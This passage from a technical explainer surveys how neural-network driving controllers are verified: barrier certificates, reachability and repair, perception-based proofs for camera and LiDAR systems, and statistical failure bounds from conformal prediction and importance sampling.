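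They tested this on a point moving through a two-dimensional maze, which is much simpler than a car. Their method settled every case in under six seconds, for networks of up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. When given the whole question at once, the logic solver ran past a one-hour limit for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. The proposed set failed in one of the 18 cases. This did not show that the controller was unsafe, because a different set might have worked.

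A barrier certificate describes such a set by means of a function h of the state, which is non-negative inside the set and negative at every unsafe state. For the two cars, a suitable function is the distance left over once both have stopped:

h = d − L − v²/(2b) + w²/(2B)

As before, this requires b to be no larger than B, and a separate check that the cars don't already overlap. At 25 m/s with 31.5 m between the cars' midpoints, h is 3.1 m, which leaves room to coast for 0.1 s but not to accelerate at 2 m/s². In a continuous-time model, the usual requirement is that h never falls faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never crosses zero.

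For two cars in one lane, this function can be derived with school-level mechanics, but few driving tasks have such a simple formula. Researchers therefore train a network to serve as h by sampling many states and penalising the network wherever it breaks one of the conditions. The learned function is only a candidate, because the conditions may hold at every sampled state and still fail at states between them.

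To verify the candidate, a tool divides the state space into cells. For each cell, it bounds the controller's command, then the vehicle's next state, and then the value of h at that next state. For the proof to hold, every state in the cell with a non-negative h must lead to a next state where h is also non-negative. For a continuous-time model, the tool must also bound how steeply the certificate network changes. If a cell contains a real violation, researchers can add the violating state to the training data and retrain. They must then recheck every cell, because retraining may break a condition that held before.

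Such a query uses the controller once and the certificate twice, at the current and next states. Until recently, the standard file format for verification problems could not express this. Ladner and colleagues report that its new version, introduced with the 2026 competition, allows several networks and nonlinear operations in one problem. This should make certificates easier to check with different tools, though the tools don't yet support all of the new format.

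The conditions don't guarantee that the certificate is useful. A network could be negative almost everywhere and describe a tiny safe set, such as one containing only states in which two cars are parked far apart. Requiring the set to contain all permitted starting states prevents this, as long as those states cover ordinary driving.

A safety filter can also use a learned certificate, but it works only if every state in the safe set has at least one command that doesn't lower h too far. Searching all commands for every state would be slow, so the engineer can instead choose one command in advance (full braking for the two cars) and prove that it always suffices.

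Some filters are networks that output the corrected command directly. An engineer can verify one as if it were the controller, with the main controller's proposed command as an additional input. The proof must then cover every command the main controller could propose, for example anything from −8 to 2 m/s². A successful proof holds for any main controller whose commands stay in that range.

### Choosing a method

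| | Output bounds | Closed-loop reachability | Invariant or barrier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a proof covers | One command, over a region of inputs | All motion up to a fixed time | All motion, with no time limit |
| State variables | Few if the tool splits inputs, many if it splits neurons | Up to about a dozen, depending on the motion | Preferably a handful |
| Network size | The largest networks | Tens to hundreds of neurons in the benchmarks above | About 2,000 neurons in the maze |
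| Usual obstacle | Too many neurons that could be on or off | Error that grows at each step | Finding a suitable set |

The limits in the table are rough. Every tool that Akinwande and colleagues tried failed on the docking task, which has only four state variables, while CLIPPER computed a reachable set for a 12-variable aircraft model in about 15 s. How strongly the variables interact and how far the system turns can matter more than the number of variables.

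Methods that divide the state space into cells are more directly affected by the number of variables. Dividing the gap and two speeds into 20 intervals each gives 8,000 cells. With three more variables, such as lateral position, heading and steering angle, the same resolution needs 64 million. Tools can use larger cells where the answer is obvious, but with enough variables there are still too many cells to check.

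Reachability is the natural first choice for a short manoeuvre with a definite end, such as a lane change, because it needs no invariant and the end of the manoeuvre sets the time limit. A time limit makes little sense for continuous tasks such as following another car, so it is worth searching for an invariant.

Proving safety is much easier when an invariant is already available. The following-distance condition specifies which accelerations keep the two cars in the safe set, so the proof only has to establish that the network never outputs a larger one. This requires bounding the network's output over three inputs, with no time steps. A later section describes a highway controller that researchers verified this way with a tool called NCubeV.

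### When the proof fails

A verification run can also end with a counterexample or with no answer. If the constant in the two-neuron network were −6.9 instead of −7.2, the network would brake at only 4.9 m/s² at a gap of 18 m. This would be a counterexample, and anyone could confirm it by running the network. The bound of −4.8 in the worked example neither proved the network safe nor gave a counterexample, because no actual gap produced that command.

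Looking for counterexamples first can save a lot of time. Sasaki and colleagues explain that CORA simulates random runs before it attempts most proofs. If a run violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with rigorous bounds, because ordinary simulation has small errors. Four of the 12 instances in the CLIPPER comparison had specifications that appear not to hold, so trying to prove them would probably have wasted time.

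After confirming a counterexample, an engineer should first check whether the car could actually be in its starting state. If the crash begins at a speed that the car can't reach, the engineer should narrow the stated assumptions and run the proof again. If the state is realistic, the controller has to change. When a result is undecided, the engineer can try smaller regions, better shapes or a longer computation. If only some regions remain undecided, the engineer can claim safety for the proven regions and make sure that the vehicle never starts in the undecided ones.

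Retraining a controller on the counterexamples adjusts the whole network, so it may introduce new failures elsewhere and may never produce a version that passes verification. Blocking the command just before a crash often doesn't help either, because the car may already be going too fast to stop.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a failed proof to find where the controller needs repair. Their method, ReachECO, works on networks that round their inputs and run as digital circuits. Such a network outputs the same command throughout each small cell of states, so a tool can change the command in one cell without changing the others.

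Suppose the reachability calculation finds a possible collision just after step 10. ReachECO looks for another command at step 10 that avoids it. If there is none, it goes back to step 9 and looks for a command there that leaves a safe choice at step 10, whatever the model does in between. It continues backwards until it finds such a command or reaches the starting states. It also records the states from which nothing can prevent a collision, so it doesn't have to examine them again.

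Repairs for different failures may require different commands in the same cell. A solver therefore chooses one command per cell that meets all the requirements, staying close to the original controller where possible. ReachECO then resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes could affect. If it finishes, the repaired controller has a proof. It may also stop without one, particularly when the enclosures are too loose or too few commands are available.

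Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on five cruise-control networks. It repaired and verified each one in about 19 s on average when given only the definition of a collision, with full braking as the sole replacement command. The repairs also improved the controllers' mean score on the training objective from 2,434 to 3,861. When the researchers supplied the set of hopeless states in advance, the time fell to about 2 s and the repair altered about 8% of the controller's decisions. Repeated verification and retraining with the same advance information took 25 s and altered 97% of decisions. A different retraining method, given only the definition of a collision, produced no controllers that were free of violations in testing.

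The small steering task Car2D illustrates an undecided result. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability calculation found a possible violation after three steps. Simulation may have missed a rare failure, or the enclosure may have been too loose. The repair did not require knowing which explanation was correct. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the new controller passed.

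All five cruise-control proofs hold without a time limit, because the reachable sets stopped growing. Within the model, a controller with such a proof needs no backup to stay safe. But the model assumes that the lead car keeps a constant speed, so the proof no longer applies once the lead car brakes. Covering that case would mean repeating the repair with a model that includes braking, and the search grows quickly as the time horizon lengthens.

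### Whether to trust the verifier

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they have bugs. Running the network on a false counterexample easily exposes it, but a false proof is harder to notice because it provides no input to run. VNN-COMP faces the same difficulty because generally nobody knows the right answers in advance. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but a false proof also receives 10 points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

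Ladner and colleagues also describe a flaw in the earlier rules, under which the judges allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits. One tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output satisfies its condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the result can't be used to penalise a tool that reported a proof.

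Rounding causes this trouble because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round to a fixed number of digits. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, if you start with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Software may perform operations in a different order on different hardware, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

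In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) review how rounding affects proofs. Researchers have found inputs that violate a "proved" property when the network runs in ordinary computer arithmetic. Others have constructed networks with hidden behaviour that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. These are deliberately difficult cases. In a small controller with moderate weights, rounding will usually change the command by much less than the smallest difference the brakes can reproduce.

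Quantization can have a larger effect. Developers often store a network's numbers as small integers so that it runs faster on cheap hardware, which rounds each number to the nearest available value. If the two-neuron network stored −7.2 as −7.0, its weakest braking would drop from 5.2 to 5.0 m/s², leaving no margin in the proof. Slightly coarser rounding could make the property false.

The best remedy is to verify the network in the form that the car will run. Methods exist for integer networks, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless the numbers overflow. ReachECO's controllers are digital circuits, so a repair is exact down to the last bit. For networks that use floating-point arithmetic, Cordeiro and colleagues find that tools for verifying the program code itself still can't handle realistic sizes. A developer can instead bound the rounding error and prove that the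 property holds with at least that much margin. A closed-loop proof can treat the error as an additional small disturbance at each step. The bound applies only to the software and hardware it was derived for, so the developer has to check it again after an update to either.

Some verifiers can guard against their own bugs by recording their reasoning in a proof certificate, which a much simpler program then checks. Proof certificates are unrelated to barrier certificates. The verifier Marabou produces them. Its original checker used ordinary computer arithmetic and so had rounding errors, but researchers have since written a slower one that uses exact arithmetic. A test that needs less computation is to run the network on many random inputs and check whether every output falls within the computed bounds. Any output outside the bounds reveals a bug, but the test can't prove that there are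 none. ACT, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, has such a test built in.

A checked proof about the network does not cover the calculation of the vehicle's motion. In ReachECO, the researchers wrote the formulas for this calculation separately for each task. They disclose that they first derived some of them with help from generative AI tools and then reviewed them. An error in these formulas would invalidate the safety proof even if the network analysis were perfect, so the formulas also need independent checking. A reasonable minimum is to simulate the closed loop from many starting states and confirm that each run stays inside the computed sets.

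## Verifying controllers that read camera or LiDAR data

The proofs described so far cover networks that take a few numbers as input, such as the gap and the two speeds, but many driving networks read the sensor's output directly. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) studies lane keeping with a network that takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, or 393,216 numbers per image. These are far too many inputs for a tool to split into ranges, as it can with three state variables.

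A closed-loop proof also requires a description of the inputs the network may receive in each state. If the network receives the measured gap, the possible inputs are the true gap plus or minus a sensor error. If it receives camera images, the possible inputs when a car is 30 m ahead are all the images the camera could take, in any light, with any make of car and any scenery behind it. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that there is no established way to describe such a set mathematically. A tool could let every pixel vary independently within some range, but a range wide enough to turn day into night also contains images that no camera could produce. The network may fail on some of those images, but this would not show that it drives unsafely.

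LiDAR, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, is easier to model. In a corridor with straight walls, geometry predicts every reading.

### A race car in a hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) verified neural networks that steered an F1/10 car, a race car one-tenth the size of a real one. The car drove at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 m/s, through hallways joined by right-angled turns. Each network computed a steering angle of up to 15 degrees left or right directly from LiDAR distance readings, without a separate step to estimate the car's position.

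In the model, each reading is the perpendicular distance to a wall divided by the cosine of the ray's angle from that perpendicular. This makes some readings very sensitive to the car's heading. If the wall is 1 m away, turning the car by 2 degrees changes a ray that points straight at the wall by less than a millimetre, but lengthens a ray at 75 degrees by 58 cm. Near a corner, the calculation has to consider up to four walls. When it can't determine which wall a ray hits, it has to follow each possibility separately.

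The researchers used two algorithms, DDPG and TD3, to train the networks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good outcomes in trial runs. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and received only 21, 41 or 61 of the 1,081 rays in a full scan.

The researchers tried to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, long enough to take one turn. The tool, Verisig, divided the strip into slices at most 0.5 cm wide and analysed each one. It verified seven of the twelve 21-ray networks and ran out of time on four, and the software crashed on the last. For the smaller 41-ray network, it verified 98 of 100 slices, and the researchers stopped the runs on the other two after 24 hours. It ran out of time on the larger 41-ray network and both 61-ray networks. The practical limit was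 therefore about 40 rays, or 4% of a full scan.

Network verifiers have become much faster since 2019, but analyzing the network took only about 10% of the computing time. The rest went to analyzing the car's motion and the hallway, and that work grew exponentially with the number of LiDAR rays.

The researchers then drove a real car in a hallway with the same dimensions. Some surfaces were reflective, and the scanner reports open space when a ray bounces off one. They tested each of the twelve 21-ray networks in ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them exposed. The table groups the published counts by training algorithm and by whether Verisig had verified the network.

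| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All (12) | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surroundings match the model. However, verified networks drove safely in 91% of covered runs and unverified ones in 90%, so the experiment can't show that verified networks drive more safely. The small difference doesn't discredit the proofs, since an undecided network may still be safe.

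Verified networks crashed in six of the 70 runs with the surfaces covered, even though a run counted as safe if the car avoided the walls, which is easier than staying 0.3 m away. The researchers attribute these crashes to laser faults that remained after the surfaces were covered. With the surfaces exposed, one verified network crashed in all ten runs. Its proof may have been correct, but it assumed that every laser ray measures the distance to a wall.

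The training algorithm predicted performance in the exposed hallway much better than the verification result did. When the researchers randomly deleted five rays near the corner in simulation, the network that had crashed all ten times was safe in 24% of runs, while two TD3 networks were safe in 75% and 83%. The researchers could therefore easily reproduce the fault, but they could not train a network that handled it.

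### Learning the scanner's faults

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used the same car and added the faults to the model. They kept the geometric formula and trained a second network on the recorded drives to predict which rays would fail at each position and heading. The model sets those rays to the scanner's maximum range, as a reflection would. Training a network to predict distances directly would have been harder, because a ray's distance can jump from the wall to open space, while a neural network's output changes continuously.

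They also trained a denoiser, a small network that turns a faulty scan into a clean one before it reaches the controller. They then used Verisig to prove that a car with the denoiser and one of the TD3 controllers takes the turn safely from the same 20 cm strip, with the learned faults included. The proof needed 8,236 separate pieces, which took about three hours each on average and would have taken almost three years if run one after another.

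This result depends on how well the fault model matches the real scanner. The version used in the proof reproduced 87% of whole scans correctly, but it was tested on the same 115 drives it was trained on because there was too little data to set any aside. For the controller in the proof, it predicted that 92% of runs without the denoiser would be safe, close to the 90% observed. For another controller it predicted 29%, although none of the real runs had been safe. Steering commands based on the modelled scans were close to the real ones on average, but sometimes differed by the full 30-degree range. Waite and colleagues leave a physical test of the verified combination to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the denoiser would have prevented the 2019 crashes.

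### Bounding the perception error

A hallway is simple enough for an explicit sensor model, but a motorway in the rain isn't. One alternative is to leave the images out of the proof and make an assumption about what the perception software reports. A perception contract gives, for each true state, the set of estimates that the software may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in the permitted conditions, the software's actual estimates always fall within the set.
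- Correctness: the controller keeps the vehicle safe for every estimate in the set.

Suppose a perception contract for the two cars says that the camera software reports the gap to within 10%. Engineers can prove that the controller is safe whenever the contract holds by treating the error as a bounded disturbance and using the methods for small state-based controllers. They can only test whether the software meets the contract, because that depends on the real camera and weather. Researchers first used perception contracts for lane following, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied them to aircraft landing.

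While driving, the car has access to the estimate but not the true state, so it has to use the contract in reverse, inferring the range of possible true states from the estimate. If the software reports a gap of 25 m, the true gap lies between 22.7 and 27.8 m. At 25 m/s, the following-distance condition requires more than 23.4 m even when the follower is already braking. The true gap could be smaller than that, so the car should brake hard, although the reported gap looks sufficient.

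Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, automate this reasoning. They train a network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. The network's weights are randomised, so repeated runs on one estimate produce a spread of possible true states, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of these. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the true state is always in the spread and if any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

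That second condition suits braking, since braking that is hard enough for a short gap is also hard enough for a longer one. Steering is harder because a car near the left edge of its lane and one near the right edge may be equally close to leaving it but need opposite commands.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a lead car. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With the camera software, only the nine clear-weather scenarios ended safely, and in the other 45 the car hit the lead car or left its lane. The researchers chose the other five kinds of weather to be extreme, so 45 out of 54 is not a failure rate for ordinary driving.

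The correction prevented failure in 33 of the 45 scenarios that had failed without it, and lengthened those trips by only 2.8% on average. It caused no failures in clear weather. In the 12 scenarios that still failed, the true state had fallen outside the spread at some point. On new data, the spread contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to about one reading in eleven.

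Contracts remove the need to describe the images. The correctness proof covers even an image unlike anything in the training data, provided that the resulting estimate is within the bound. Checking that condition requires testing, and tests in fog don't show that the bound will hold in snow.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

Another approach is to train a network to produce the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) did this for an aircraft that taxis by camera. Its generator takes the aircraft's state and a few latent variables, which represent everything else that affects the image, such as the light, and outputs a plausible image. Feeding that image into the controller combines the two into one network with no pixel inputs, so the closed-loop tools can analyse it.

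Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, extended the method to emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s, and a neural network uses camera images to choose how hard to brake. They divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and tried to prove, for each cell, that the car stops in time.

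The first analysis couldn't prove anything safe, even for a car that was barely moving and almost 60 m from the obstacle. It divided the car's possible positions into cells 60 cm long and recorded only which cells the car could be in. At 0.3 m/s, a car covers just 1.5 cm in one control period of 0.05 s, but once it could have crossed into the next cell, the calculation allowed it to be anywhere in that cell. Over repeated steps, the car's calculated position could therefore advance by up to a whole cell per step until it hit the obstacle.

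They reduced the problem by joining several control periods into one larger network and returning to cells only after the last period. With three periods joined, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Random simulation found crashes from 3,463 other cells, and 3,868 remained undecided. Some crashes were unavoidable, since no car can stop from 30 m/s within a few metres. As with the taxiing aircraft discussed earlier, slowing the controller made the proof easier but the driving slightly worse. Running it at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz left only 3.5% of cells undecided and increased the number of unsafe cells by 4.4%.

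The method also worked for a controller with transformer layers, which many large vision models use. Cai and colleagues proved 5,707 cells safe for this controller and left 7.8% undecided. The controller is far larger than those in closed-loop benchmarks at the time, which typically had a few dozen neurons.

These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. Cai and colleagues say that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. The 2021 work measured how well its generator covered the plausible images, which helps to judge the gap but doesn't bound what the controller does with the missing images. The braking generator may also produce little variety, because each of its four latent variables could vary by only 0.01 either way, compared with 0.8 for the two in the taxiing study. The researchers say that changes such as wider ranges, more latent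 variables and sharper images would need faster methods.

### Proving bounds over a range of weather

In September 2026, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, published proofs for networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. They make no attempt to cover all images. Using CARLA, they photographed the same view twice from the same position, once in clear weather and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then considered every blend of the two:

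blended image = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

The strength s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (fully degraded). The verifier has to cover only this one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces and bounded the steering over each, with the same kind of line-based bounds as in the two-neuron example.

To decide how much steering change is acceptable, they worked out how far a constant steering error e would push the car sideways in time T:

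sideways drift = v²T²e / (2W)

Here v is the speed, W is the distance between the front and rear axles, and e is in radians. The simulated car drove at 8.9 m/s and had 0.67 m to spare on each side of its lane. With T set to 1.85 s, the largest acceptable error is about 0.84 degrees. The proof requires the average steering change over the whole lap to stay below this limit, even if the strength of the fog or darkness differs at every point along the road.

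On each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial, the researchers tested one network trained only in clear weather and another trained in all four conditions. The proof agreed with the simulated laps in ten of the twelve informative comparisons. All six highway comparisons agreed, but the researchers had chosen T from the highway laps. With the same T, four of the six arterial comparisons agreed. In the other two, the network drove safely but the proof failed. The verifier had found real patterns of fog and darkness, varying from point to point, that pushed the average steering change past the limit. Such patterns never occurred in the laps because CARLA applies the same weather to the whole road.

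Two of the matches are less convincing than they look. On the arterial, the clear-trained network left its lane in full fog and in full low sun. The verifier rejected it in both conditions, but because of blends at intermediate strengths, about 0.4 for fog and 0.6 for low sun. At full strength, where the car left the lane, the average steering change was 69% of the limit for fog and 37% for low sun. Ghalan and colleagues argue that the intermediate strengths explain these failures. However, a check at full strength alone would have passed the network in both conditions, so the criterion did not detect the failures at the strength where they occurred.

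One possible reason is that the steering error is averaged over a whole lap, so a low average doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane. An arterial lap takes over four minutes. An error of twice the limit that lasted 10 s could put the car out of its lane, yet it would add only about 8% of the limit to the lap average. Another possible reason is that the recorded images don't show the road from the positions a car reaches once it begins to drift.

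The proof covers only the blended images. It is unclear how closely these resemble real weather of intermediate strength, since mixing a day picture with a night picture produces something like a double exposure, not dusk. Even small differences from the simulator's images can matter. The researchers first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with random variation, which two fixed pictures can't represent.

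The method can still find weaknesses quickly. One calculation took a few minutes, about as long as driving one test case in the simulator, and covered every strength at 133 points along the arterial. The intermediate strengths it flagged would be sensible conditions to drive next.

### Perception error at runtime

When perception is unreliable, a shield can't look up which actions are safe because it doesn't know the current state for certain. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) models this problem with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller sees only uncertain signs of the true state and keeps a probability for each possible state. An interval POMDP uses ranges of probabilities to account for not knowing exactly how often perception errs.

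The method uses labelled data to estimate how often the perception network reports each answer for each true state, with a confidence interval for each rate. These rates don't depend on how often the vehicle visits each state, so data collected with one controller remain useful for another. At every step, the shield updates the range of probabilities for each state and permits an action only if the action's probability of being safe is high enough across the whole range.

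The numerical example in the paper is easy to apply to the two cars. Suppose the gap is either long or short, and coasting is safe only if it is long. The shield currently gives "long" a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Perception now reports "long", which it does 70 to 90% of the time when the gap is long and 20 to 40% of the time when it is short. In the worst case, the updated probability is:

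(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

In the best case it is 0.87. If the shield requires at least 0.6 in the worst case, it forbids coasting. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and allow coasting.

The resulting guarantee weakens quickly over time. If each permitted action is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At ten decisions per second, 20 steps take two seconds. The actual probability may be much higher, but this lower bound alone would not support a safety claim about a whole car journey.

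Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four simulated tasks, none of which involved road driving. The closest was aircraft taxiing, with 16 states and error rates taken from a real taxiing perception network. At the settings that minimised failures, 25.5% of 20-step runs left the safe region, compared with 35.5% for a less cautious shield that used single estimates of the error rates. The more cautious shield blocked every action in 21.5% of runs, compared with 15.5% for the other. A road vehicle whose actions were all blocked would need a backup controller that could make it safe without relying on its exact position.

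Computing the full range of probabilities was practical for the tasks with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344. The two-car grid described earlier would have 8,000 states. The model also assumes that each perception error depends only on the current state, not on earlier errors. But a dirty lens can produce the same wrong answer in many consecutive frames, and the shield would treat each repetition as new evidence.

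## Bounding the probability of failure by statistical verification

Verifiers left several of the cases above undecided, including many starting states in the study of camera-based emergency braking. When verifiers can't produce a proof, engineers can run the complete system many times and bound how often it fails. This only requires running the system, so it works regardless of the size of the network or the number of pixels. The bound depends on how engineers choose the runs.

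For the two cars, one run could be a simulated encounter in which the driver in front brakes. A run fails if the cars touch. Engineers draw each run independently from a distribution of speeds, gaps, braking rates and levels of tyre grip.

### Counting failures

Suppose that each run fails with the same unknown probability p. All n runs then succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

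(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n. A thousand clean runs therefore support a failure probability below 0.3%. Supporting a limit of one failure in ten million runs takes about 30 million clean runs. At ten seconds each, that is more than nine years of driving, which is feasible in simulation on many computers at once but not on a test track.

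The Clopper-Pearson method extends this reasoning to tests in which some runs fail. If k runs fail, the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%.

| Failures | Upper limit after 1,000 runs | Runs needed to support "below 0.3%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.47% | about 1,580 |
| 2 | 0.63% | about 2,100 |
| 5 | 1.05% | about 3,500 |

Engineers have to fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep testing until the bound looks low enough, it will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests, covered later with runtime monitors, correct for this. Engineers also can't repair the controller after a failure and keep counting the earlier clean runs, because, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes, tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Repeating the same 1,000 runs on the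 repaired controller doesn't help much either, since the engineers had already seen those runs when they made the repair.

The runs must also be independent, so it is safer to treat each whole encounter, with separately drawn conditions, as one run. Consecutive control periods from one drive are not independent, because a dirty lens would affect all of them.

Many developers test scenarios that engineers picked because they look dangerous. Like other searches for failures, these tests don't give a failure rate until someone works out how often each kind of scenario occurs on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk among the open problems. It also finds that neither scenario-based testing nor mileage-based testing is always better.

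### Bounding a quantity with conformal prediction

Counting failures records only whether each run failed. Engineers often prefer to bound a quantity, such as the error in the measured gap, because a proof can then use the bound. Conformal prediction provides such a bound without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution or how the network works.

Suppose an engineer records 999 runs and scores each one by the largest amount by which the camera software overestimated the gap. The 990th smallest score might be 1.8 m. In a new run from the same distribution, the overestimate will then stay within 1.8 m with a probability of at least 99%.

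This holds because the new run and the 999 calibration runs are all drawn in the same way, so the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It is among the lowest 990 with probability 990/1,000. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule. For K calibration runs and an allowed failure probability δ, the bound is the score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The method gives a finite bound only if K is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is 99 runs for a 99% target.

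The score can also be the safety margin. If the engineer records the smallest gap between the cars in each of the 999 runs, the tenth smallest recorded gap is a 99% lower bound on the smallest gap in a new run. If this bound is positive, the cars avoid contact in a new run with a probability of at least 99%.

The 99% is an average over both the new run and the calibration runs. If the calibration runs happen to be unusually easy, the bound will be too low. With 999 runs, about one calibration set in twenty yields a bound that new runs exceed more than 1.6% of the time. Lindemann and colleagues describe a stricter version that limits this risk by using a higher-ranked score as the bound. Here, the 995th smallest score gives at least 95% confidence that no more than 1% of new runs will exceed it.

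Neither version holds separately for each situation. If 5% of the runs take place in fog, the bound could hold in every clear run but only 80% of the foggy ones, and still hold in 99% of runs overall. Lindemann and colleagues explain that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite list of inputs. With a short list of conditions, an engineer can calibrate for each one separately, but each needs its own data.

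The same limitation applies to a particular drive. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that a system certified as safe with probability 0.99 may be in one of the unsafe 1% of runs, and that a runtime monitor is needed to detect this.

### Simulating rare failures

Ruling out a high failure rate takes fewer runs than estimating a low one. Ordinary random simulation needs roughly 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a one-in-a-thousand event, which takes ten million runs to estimate to within 1%. For an event with a probability of one in ten million, even a 10% error would take a billion runs, and nearly all of them would end without the event occurring.

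Importance sampling saves runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the lead car brakes hard in 1% of real encounters, and the engineer makes it brake hard in half of the simulated ones. Each crash in a hard-braking run then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 of a crash. If 10,000 runs produce 40 such crashes and no others, the estimated probability is 40 × 0.02/10,000, or 8 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, the engineer would expect fewer than one crash in the same number of runs.

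*A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles* (2017) proves that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. If a situation has probability f in real traffic and q in the simulation, its crashes are weighted by f/q. The situation occurs in the simulation with frequency q, so it contributes q × f/q = f, its real probability. The proof requires q to be above zero wherever a crash is possible in real traffic, as *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) states explicitly. If the simulation never includes a lead car stopping on dry tarmac while the follower is on ice, the estimate omits those crashes, and this can't be detected from the results.

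A very small q also makes the estimate unreliable. A crash that the simulation almost never draws carries a very large weight, so the estimate may look low and stable until one such run makes it many times larger. The binomial limits above don't apply to weighted runs either. Choosing q well is therefore the main difficulty, and *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) reports that it remained an unsolved problem for complex scenarios.

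Adaptive search uses simulation results to choose the sampling distribution. In the cross-entropy method, the engineer simulates a batch of ordinary traffic, selects the most dangerous runs (say the worst 1%), and shifts the sampling distribution towards them. After several rounds, dangerous runs are common. The engineer then draws a fresh set of runs from the final distribution and weights them as before.

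*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this to a simulated 2 km stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. The car under test shared the road with five others driven by neural networks trained to imitate recorded human driving. The search could vary the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 weights of the network that drove the traffic. It shifted towards scenarios in which the tested car was boxed in, the cars behind it went 20% faster, and the other drivers changed lanes and braked hard more often.

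The study measured how often the time to collision became very short, which does not always mean a crash. For a driving network that used camera images and LiDAR, it compared 50,000 weighted runs with 50,000 ordinary ones. At a threshold of 0.22 s, the estimated rate was 5.9 events per 100,000 runs (standard error 1.8) from the weighted runs and 11.3 (standard error 4.6) from the ordinary runs. Overall, the search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling.

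That gain is useful but modest, and the search requires additional runs. It used about 20,000 for this network and 500,000 for a simpler network without camera input, five times as many as the final estimate. For the camera network, the weighted estimates were lower than the ordinary ones at all four thresholds. At 0.24 s, the weighted estimate was 19 per 100,000 and the ordinary one was 43, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. This may be chance, but a weighted estimate would also be too low if it missed some kinds of crash. It would be prudent to repeat such an estimate with a different sampling distribution before relying on it.

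The result also depends on the measure of danger. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated the time to collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes look worse than front or rear collisions, so sideswipes were common among the dangerous runs.

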